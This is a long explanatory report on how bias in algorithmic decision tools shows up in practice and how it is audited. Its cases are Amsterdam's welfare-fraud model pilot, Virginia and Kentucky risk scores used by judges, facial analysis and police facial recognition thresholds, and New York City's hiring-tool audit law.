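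Groups can also change in size. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a fair model as one whose predictions stay stable when the mix of groups changes. If each group's applicants otherwise stay the same, the overall selection rate stays constant for every mix only when the model meets demographic parity. With the original Smart Check, a rise in the non-Dutch share of applicants from 30% to 50% would increase the overall share flagged from 40% to 44%. The paper's method gives guarantees for any mix of groups, but not for changes in base rates within a group, which seem the more serious risk in Amsterdam.

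Medical research has found that corrections for bias can fail in new places. In 2024 Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that models for detecting disease in medical images, mostly chest X-rays, used signs of a patient's demographic group as shortcuts. Correcting for this closed the fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the corrected models were often no longer the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there. A hospital choosing between corrected models would therefore learn little from the developer's test set about which would be fairest for its patients.

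### Outcomes nobody observes

The false positive rate is the metric least affected by a change in base rates, but it is also one of the hardest to measure in live use. It requires a count of all honest applicants, including those the model did not flag. Unflagged applicants are not investigated, so nobody knows how many of them are honest. The true positive rate has the same problem, because it requires a count of the people the model missed.

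Amsterdam could measure both the false positive share and the false discovery rate during the pilot. The first requires only the number of applications and the results for people who were flagged, and the second requires only those results. Staff could therefore monitor the metric the city chose, which is a practical argument for it, even though they could not rely on it to stay the same.

In Lighthouse Reports' analysis, a true negative is an applicant whom the model did not flag and caseworkers saw no need to investigate. This is a reasonable substitute when nothing better exists, but it counts an applicant as honest if both the model and the caseworker overlooked a problem. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect women, for instance, they would find more of the problems the model had missed among women, and the model would look worse at detecting problems among women than among men.

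Random checks can fill this gap. Suppose a model flags 400 of 1,600 applications, and investigators confirm a problem in 150 of them. The city then investigates a random 200 of the 1,200 applications the model did not flag and finds a problem in 10, or 5%. This suggests the model missed about 60 applications with problems, so its true positive rate is 150 out of 210, or 71%, and its false positive rate is 250 out of 1,390, or 18%. With only 200 checks, the true positive rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%, while the false positive rate would barely change. Comparing groups would take more checks, because the tester would need enough people from each group.

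In the example, these checks would lead to investigations of 190 people whom the model had not flagged and the city had no other reason to suspect, which is the kind of investigation the city had set out to reduce. The same checks could also be used to study the caseworkers, and the city planned a similar pilot in 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes adding random checks to the usual ones, which are based on signals of a problem, to see whether bias plays a role in enforcement.

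### Whether the process worked

The pilot arguably served its purpose. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the results by group, and stopped when they were bad. If it had relied only on its tests before the pilot, it would have released Smart Check to screen every new application in the city. By contrast, officials in Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run code to test whether their welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

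But the pilot burdened applicants. The model sent more of them to investigators, and an investigation can delay money that someone urgently needs. The city could have learned some of this with less harm by first running the retrained model on new applications without acting on the scores. The rise in flags would have shown up within weeks, since counting them requires no investigation. The bias would have taken longer to find, because someone would have had to establish which flags were wrong. The city's first trial had done this by re-examining applications without consequences for the applicants, but the newest of those applications were over a year old when the pilot began.

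Amsterdam also stopped the pilot without having shown that caseworkers were fairer than the model, and returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about this. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Their objection is fair as far as bias goes, but the model had also failed to find problems more efficiently than caseworkers, so the city would have had little reason to keep it even if the two had been equally biased.

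The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, then called for an end to the project in March 2022. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, so 3% understates what it might have found. But a bias test compares how a system treats different groups, so it could not have settled whether the city should score every applicant. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

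The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, the consulting firm that had approved it. Few governments have produced comparable evidence, so there is no way to tell how often a monitored pilot catches what earlier tests missed. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which uses five years of real decisions to independently audit a public employment service, also notes how little is known about how such systems behave once agencies use them. Amsterdam also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

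## Sentencing risk scores in Virginia: what judges did with them

In 2002 Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation for diversion, which meant probation or, for people facing prison, sometimes a shorter term in jail. Judges could ignore the recommendation, and did so in more than half of these cases. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the tool barely changed the overall incarceration rate or the statewide racial gap in sentences, but led to harsher sentences for people under 23. Young people would have fared much worse if judges had always followed the score. Testing before release could have shown that the score was unfavourable to young people, but not how much it would affect their sentences.

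### A model's bias and a decision's bias

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, separates a model's prediction from the rule that turns it into an action, such as a cut-off, and from the final decision. When a person makes that decision, the share of a group that receives leniency is

r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of the group that the tool recommends for leniency, a is the share of those people who get it, and b is the share of everyone else who gets it anyway. A tester can calculate r from old files. But a and b depend on the judges, and they may differ between groups.

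Among defendants facing similar prison terms under Virginia's guidelines, the tool rated roughly 50% of older people and 35% of people under 23 as low risk. If judges had always followed it, there would have been a 15-point gap in diversion rates. Judges actually diverted 44% of the people with a recommendation and 16% of those without one. If they had applied those rates equally to both age groups, they would have diverted 30% of older people and 26% of younger people. But at the same score, judges were also six or seven percentage points more likely to divert a young person. Adding six points raises the rate for young people to 32%, slightly above the rate for older people, although the tool still rates fewer young people as low risk.

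The tool may still have harmed young people. Judges were already lenient with them before its introduction, sending 73% of eligible young defendants to jail or prison, compared with 81% of all eligible defendants. The researchers therefore had to compare sentences before and after 2002 to find the tool's effect.

### How the study worked

The score was the total of points assigned on a checklist for factors such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, four more than having five or more previous adult incarcerations. Race was not an input, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk rating than Black defendants facing the same recommended sentence. Previous incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the racial difference in scores.

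Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just above and just below the cut-off, who were very similar apart from the recommendation. The recommendation did influence judges, since people who narrowly missed a low-risk rating were six percentage points more likely to be locked up and received sentences about 23% longer.

To measure the tool's overall effect, the researchers used a difference-in-differences calculation:

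effect = (eligible cases after − eligible cases before) − (ineligible cases after − ineligible cases before)

Subtracting the change in ineligible cases removes trends that affected all sentencing. The method assumes that the two kinds of case would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and nothing in the years before 2002 suggested they wouldn't. The researchers then compared this effect between racial groups and between age groups.

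Incarceration didn't fall, because harsher sentences for people with higher scores offset the leniency for people with low ones. Judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning, though nobody had intended it as one. The 2019 paper found that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one point, and the version published in 2024 reports no detectable gain in public safety.

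The statewide racial gap in sentence length did not clearly change, although the data could not rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the judges who seemed to respond most to the tool, the relative increase was about 17%. The researchers call this a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, since those judges may differ from others in many ways.

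Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet the incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by five percentage points after judges began using it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they would otherwise have avoided.

### Predicted and observed effects

A developer could try to predict a tool's effect by assuming that judges will follow it. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) simulates four ways judges could do so in nonviolent cases. The table compares these simulations with what happened, with all changes in percentage points.

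| What judges do | Change in incarceration rate | Extra change for Black defendants | Extra change for people under 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone rated low risk, and sentence the rest as they actually did | −19.3 | +3.4 | +12.1 |
| The same, but give 12 months in jail to low-risk people facing prison | −7.3 | −0.2 | +7.6 |
| As in the row above, but give everyone else the average sentence for their score and guideline range | +4.7 | −2.3 | +11.4 |
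| Release everyone rated low risk, and give everyone else that average sentence | −7.3 | +1.2 | +15.8 |
| Observed | No clear change | No clear change | +4 |

The prediction for race depends on the assumptions, and none of the four racial estimates for incarceration is significant at the 5% level. For age, under every set of assumptions, judges who followed the risk scores would have widened the gap by about two to four times as much as real judges did.

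Young people reoffend more often, which raises their risk scores, but courts have long considered them less to blame. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) describes research by Stevenson and Slobogin on this conflict. They found that 18-year-olds' COMPAS scores for violent crime were, on average, twice as high as those of 40-year-olds, and that seven other tools gave youth at least as much weight as criminal history.

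A tool can therefore be well calibrated by age and still recommend sentences that many judges consider unjust. Judges who are lenient towards a high-risk 19-year-old are more likely disagreeing about what sentences are for than making a mistake, though an accuracy test would count their leniency as one. A more accurate score wouldn't settle that disagreement.

Judges had other reasons to ignore the score. Some told researchers they had no training in using it or no diversion programs to send people to, according to the Equal Justice Initiative. The tool was also a weak predictor. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it scored the first higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

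### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky offers a cleaner test of a recommendation's effect because judges there already had the predictions. The state's tool gave defendants 0 to 24 points, and judges learned whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to put up money, known as "no money bail". It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) reports that about 90% of cases qualified, but that before the law judges had set no money bail in only 32% of those.

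Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used high-risk cases as the comparison group. The law increased lenient bail in the other cases by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels before the law required them to look, so part of the increase could come from the predictions rather than the recommendation. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 81% of cases, which would mean that the recommendation caused most of the increase.

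The rate of lenient bail rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. A test of the tool would have found only the 3.3-point gap.

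Most of the racial difference came from where people were arrested. When Albright's analysis accounted for judges responding differently to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to change their decisions less for everyone. In an invented example, judges in two counties both gave lenient bail to 30% of defendants before the law. Afterward, the judge in county A gives it to 50%, and the judge in county B, where more of the defendants are Black, gives it to 35%. Black defendants overall then benefit less from the law, even if each judge treats Black and white defendants the same.

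| | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|
| County A | 475 of 950 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| County B | 175 of 500 (35%) | 175 of 500 (35%) |
| Both | 650 of 1,450 (45%) | 200 of 550 (36%) |

The law has produced a nine-point racial gap even though neither judge treats the races differently. The gap would close if the judge in county B used the recommendation as often as the judge in county A does. Training judges to avoid personal bias would do little to reduce it.

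The racial result deserves some caution because Albright's 2025 version leaves it out of the abstract and outline. That version focuses on the overall effect, which it puts at 30% to 40% for cases near the cut-off.

### Experiments with biased recommendations

Experiments can show what the same people would have decided with a different recommendation, which court records can't. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe a 2025 résumé-screening experiment at the University of Washington with 528 participants. Those given a biased AI followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Those who worked alone, or with an AI that had no racial preference, chose candidates of each race at about equal rates. The bias in the choices of people using the biased AI therefore came largely from its recommendations, and having a human reviewer with no measurable bias gave little protection against it.

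Participants followed the AI far more often than Virginia's judges followed their tool. But they had less information than a judge with a full case file, and no actual hire depended on their choices. The experiment is good evidence that people can absorb a model's bias, but weak evidence of how often a particular employer's recruiters would do so.

Even accurate information can affect groups differently. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment by Skeem and colleagues in which practising judges sentenced defendants in invented cases. Seeing a risk assessment widened the sentencing gap between poorer and better-off defendants, possibly because it brought to mind negative stereotypes about poor people.

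### Whether human review corrects errors

Defenders of human review argue that people notice a model's mistakes. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they weren't told which were wrong. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that staff decisions produced a nine-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were chosen for investigation, while following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap.

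Virginia's judges also softened the tool's effect on young people. But at the same risk score, they gave Black defendants sentences about an eighth longer than white defendants', even after the researchers accounted for the guidelines, the judge and a second risk score that included race. The judges also didn't seem to be catching bad predictions. When they departed from the tool, their choices were unrelated to a risk score the researchers had built. That score used only recorded data, so it would have missed anything a judge learned in the courtroom.

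Human review can reduce a model's bias or add to it, and the same judges may do both. Optum said in its defence that doctors made the final choice, but the doctors also corrected little of the racial gap. An organization that relies on reviewers needs to measure their decisions by demographic group, as it would measure the model's.

### What a trial could reveal in advance

Liu (2025) points out that tests of a model's accuracy do not show how people will interact with it. Developers can learn more by giving real users old or invented cases and randomly varying whether they see a recommendation. They can also simulate decisions under several assumptions about how often people will follow the tool, and check which results hold under all of them. In Virginia, such simulations would have revealed a risk of age disparities but would not have settled whether to expect racial ones.

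Decisions in invented cases have no consequences, however. Albright thinks Kentucky's elected judges became more lenient because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime, but nobody blames a judge for a decision in an experiment. An experiment with only judges would also leave out other people who affect the outcome. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated.

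Users may also behave differently during a short trial than they do later. The jump in sentences at Virginia's cut-off was largest in the first two years and then faded. Judges diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years, but only 35% to 40% later.

A pilot in working courts avoids some of these problems. Virginia piloted a somewhat different version of the tool in six judicial circuits before the statewide launch. Stevenson and Doleac later found effects in those circuits that were broadly similar to the statewide ones. The state might have learned how the tool would affect young defendants before expanding it if it had compared their sentences with those of older defendants and with similar cases outside the pilot.

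## Facial analysis: error rates before and after a public audit

Facial analysis offers some of the clearest evidence that a bias audit can change a product. In 2018 two researchers showed that software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than it did for lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released new versions, and each cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by at least half. But the audit was public and examined software already on the market, so it provides little evidence about private tests before release. It also did not test how well software identifies individuals, the task that has led police to arrest the wrong person.

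### The Gender Shades test

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) needed a set of faces with enough darker-skinned women to measure errors for them. These women made up 7.4% of the people in Adience, an existing benchmark for gender classification. The researchers built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, in which darker-skinned women made up 21.3%. A dermatologist assigned the faces to six skin types, and the researchers grouped the three lightest as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker".

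In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through the three companies' software, which labeled each face only as "male" or "female". Overall, the systems labeled 88% to 94% of the faces correctly. The table shows the error rate for each group.

| Software | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
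| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ made almost no errors on men of either skin type, so a tester who compared only darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men would have found no problem.

Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set were African politicians and nearly all the lighter-skinned ones were European, so the gap might have come from differences in the photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, who had photos of consistent quality and a wide range of skin types. Among them, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation but doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. The researchers suggest that the software's training data may have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

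### The second audit

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. Some of the 2018 figures below are calculated from the changes it reported.

| Software | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
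|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

IBM responded fastest, releasing a new version after 66 days, but its software improved least for darker women. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for them in its own version of the test, because it counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The first audit had found that the software was least confident about darker women, so this rule excluded many of the hardest cases.

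### Whether the audit caused the improvement

IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. Error rates also fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because lighter-skinned men had almost no errors left to remove.

Amazon and Kairos cannot serve as a proper control group because nobody had run their 2017 software on the same photos. If Amazon's error rate for darker women had fallen from 50% to 31%, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft without being named in the first audit. Kairos had also discussed that audit publicly, so the audit had some effect on it too. The comparison shows that two companies in the same market still had large gaps in error rates in August 2018, but not how much they had improved or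 how much difference naming companies made.

Commercial competition and better training data might have produced the same gains without an audit. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all emphasized the importance of data, and IBM released its update so quickly that it may have started work before it saw the audit results. But if companies collected better data because of the audit, then the audit still contributed to the gains.

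Ordinary competition also gave companies little reason to concentrate on darker-skinned women. On Adience, where that group makes up 7.4% of the dataset, IBM's 17.7-point improvement for them would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.3 points. On the parliamentarians' photos, it raised overall accuracy by 3.8 points. By publishing results for each group and naming several competitors at once, the audit gave companies a new measure to compete on. It probably sped up the improvements for darker-skinned women, though the data can't show by how much. Walia and colleagues similarly conclude that the published findings helped put pressure on vendors.

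Raji and Buolamwini measured the improvement on the same photos as the original audit. They had not given the photos to any company, but that audit's paper explained how to rebuild the set, so companies could have tuned their software to similar pictures. Testing the software on a second balanced set of faces would have checked for this tuning.

The audit was also not fully independent. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the audited companies. Buolamwini helped run both audits. But the companies had no control over publication, and no law required the audit, although New York City now requires audits of hiring tools. A company that finds a 35% error rate in a private test faces no public pressure to fix it before release.

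In June 2020, during protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades in calls for such limits, but the timing suggests that the protests influenced the companies more.

### How a threshold changes the disparity

Police use facial recognition to identify people, which is a different task from classifying their sex. An improvement in classifying sex did not guarantee fairness in matching faces. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported on 189 algorithms. When the algorithms compared two photos to decide whether both showed the same person, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

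The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives more recent figures for police software. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database, which is version 5.5 of a product from the company Cognitec. The software compares a photo of an unknown person (the probe) with photos of people police have detained. It gives each pair a similarity score and returns the detainees' photos that score above a threshold.

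The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, drawn from police cadets and agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos. In the table, true positive rates cover searches for people who were in the database, and false positive rates cover searches for people who were not.

| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
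|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The software was more likely to give high scores to photos of two different Black women than to photos of two different white women, so lowering the threshold produces false matches for Black women first. The false positive rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

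At that threshold, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. This ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women probably reflects a single false match in about 800 searches. At a threshold of 0.70, the rates were 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women. The ratio fell below five, but the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. Reporting only ratios would make the lower threshold look fairer, although it produces far more false matches for both groups.

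Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches, which had differed between groups, but the software then missed more people who were in the database. It missed some groups more often than others, finding 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

The laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, among other grounds. At 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and white people had no false positives, but the laboratory judged the difference too small to be significant. The test included only 60 Black women, so that result can't rule out a real difference.

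### Why police use may differ from the test

A false positive harms someone in the database other than the person in the probe photo, usually someone of the same race and sex, whom police may then treat as a suspect. Who is falsely matched therefore depends partly on whom police search for. The laboratory estimated the effect at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in the probes reflected arrest figures for England and Wales. Black women would make up about 1% of the probes but 9% of the top false matches, while white men would make up 69% of the probes but 29% of those matches.

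The size of the database matters as well. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test says police can search about 19 million photos, roughly 106 times as many as in the test. If every comparison carried the same small, independent risk, a false positive rate of f in the test would become

1 − (1 − f)^106

in the real database. The overall rate at 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to about 19%. Real comparisons are not independent, and the test used equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, so this is only a rough guide. But a larger database gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

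The volunteers' photos were also mostly sharp and well posed, while police often use images from security cameras and doorbells. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some users had searched with images that were blurred or contained several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

The laboratory did not test how well officers catch false matches. The Home Office says a trained user and an investigator must both review every match and look for other evidence. The inspectors found that some investigators hadn't known a match was only a lead, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases.

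Laboratory results can also overstate the number of errors. ID Tech reports that in a 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which scan passing crowds for wanted people, the chance of a false match was one in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.6. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a rate in use of 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000, for 2024–25. Differences in the watchlists or the crowds might explain the gap. Only 10 of the 2,077 alerts were false. That low total is reassuring, but it is too small for a useful comparison by race.

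### What police changed after the tests

The 2023 test found no significant demographic differences at thresholds of 0.6 or above, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, but false matches disproportionately affected Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. The Metropolitan Police said the first results had given it the confidence to resume live facial recognition after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. South Wales Police also cited the study when it resumed using the technology.

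According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that a test of the Police National Database had found bias, and they ordered a higher threshold for matches. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

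The police forces' complaint has some merit, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But even at the strictest threshold in the laboratory, the system found 92% of the people in the database, so the drop in leads from 56% to 14% needs another explanation. Many of the lost leads may have been false, or true matches may have scored low because the photos were poor. The police needed to check a sample of the lost leads to find out which.

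Police and the Home Office would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use. But the Home Office says the operational setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory, that rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities in false matches were significant. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

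The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that the office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Public naming could put little pressure on anyone while the results were secret.

A vendor's improvements may also fail to reach the people its software affects. Cognitec said later versions had greatly reduced bias, but police were still using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

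The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and had the laboratory test it before use. The department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "without bias", says forces can adopt it from 2027, and promises a law requiring independent bias tests of police technology. The department's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test makes the narrower claim that the software has settings at which demographic differences are not significant. It also leaves police free to consider changing those settings later.

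## New York City's bias audit law

New York City already requires independent bias tests for hiring software, similar to those the Home Office has promised for police technology. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain screening tools only if an auditor has compared the results by race and sex within the past year. The law, Local Law 144, sets no pass mark, and employers largely decide whether it applies to them. Researchers who searched for the audits found few, and most of those lacked race or sex data for some applicants. The researchers did not measure whether the law had changed who gets hired.

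### Which tools the law covers

The city council passed the law in 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, revised its proposed rules twice after comments from employers, software developers and advocacy groups. The final version, published in the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation. It applies only if the employer bases the decision on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

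An employer that bases 40% of a hiring decision on a software score, 35% on an interview and 25% on references needs a bias audit. If it changes the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, and never lets the score overrule the other factors, it doesn't need one, even though the score still counts for 40%.

The law applies to screening at any stage of hiring or promotion. It covers job seekers only if they have applied for a specific position, but it covers any employee under consideration for promotion. Software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply needs no audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The job must also be linked to an office in the city. The employer is responsible, although a vendor may commission an audit and share it with its customers.

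Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their websites. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also notify applicants who live in the city. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### What an audit must report

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. In 1979, by contrast, the federal agencies said employers had no obligation to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men.

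If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing the Audits* that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 255 of the men and 245 of the women score above the median. The rates are 51% and 49%, so the employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 65 of them are men, the interview rates are 13% and 7%, and the ratio is 0.54.

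The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. The city's rule illustrates a valid audit with an invented tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the 12 Asian women, 25% score above the median, compared with 75% of the 16 Hispanic men, so the Asian women's ratio is 0.33. The employer in the example could publish this result and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law requires no action in response to the results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, including the city's own, which a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

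The law does not require calculations for age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues, who studied the public comments on the rules and found that industry lobbying contributed to the law's narrow focus on race and sex. Omitting age matters because the class-action claims against Workday include age discrimination. An impact ratio for age would be fairly simple to calculate if employers recorded applicants' ages. Disability would be harder, because a timed test might disadvantage a blind applicant and an applicant with depression in different ways, and perhaps few people with either condition would disclose it.

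The audit must come before the employer first uses the tool, when it has no results of its own. The audit may then rely on data from other employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different positions, or on test data, meaning any data that doesn't come from real use. After that, the employer needs a new audit every year. It can still use pooled data if it contributes its own, but the rule sets no minimum share, and pooling can hide gaps at individual employers, as it did at pymetrics. Employers may also limit the data to one region or period if the audit explains why, which leaves some room for discrimination-hacking.

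### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues organized 155 Cornell students to look for audits in October and November 2023. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers. In total, they found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

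The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Calculating a violation rate would require knowing how many employers used a covered tool and how many of those published no audit, and nobody outside the companies knows either number. An employer with no visible audit might use no such software, or might have decided that its software had too little influence on its decisions to be covered. It might also be waiting for an auditor, be unaware of the law, have hidden the audit deep in its website, or have chosen not to publish a bad result. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a visible audit "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't.

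Of the 26 employers that responded to the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right. The law's weighting test depends on a company's internal procedures, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

The sample was also unusual because it consisted mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The search took place only a few months after enforcement began, but Gerchick and colleagues, who searched periodically until November 2024, still found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

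### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 separate audits of tools from 22 vendors. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues counted only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, or about 2%.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because one counts audits and the other counts individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial groups and 14 combinations. If each had a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be

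1 − 0.97^23 ≈ 50%

Ratios in the same audit are not independent, and the two studies covered different sets of audits, but the calculation shows how a small share of low ratios can affect half of all audits.

Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. If a tool picked half of all applicants at random, and each of the 14 combined groups had 50 applicants, the most selected group would typically have a rate of about 62% and the least selected about 38%, a ratio of 0.61. With 500 applicants in each group, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.86. All the ratios below 0.8 Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, which involve more and smaller groups than comparisons by sex. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how many tools are biased. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which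 removes some of this noise but also most of the information about Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

Some audits had problems unrelated to sample size. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so an audit of them will find no bias beyond chance, even if the tool is biased against real applicants. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

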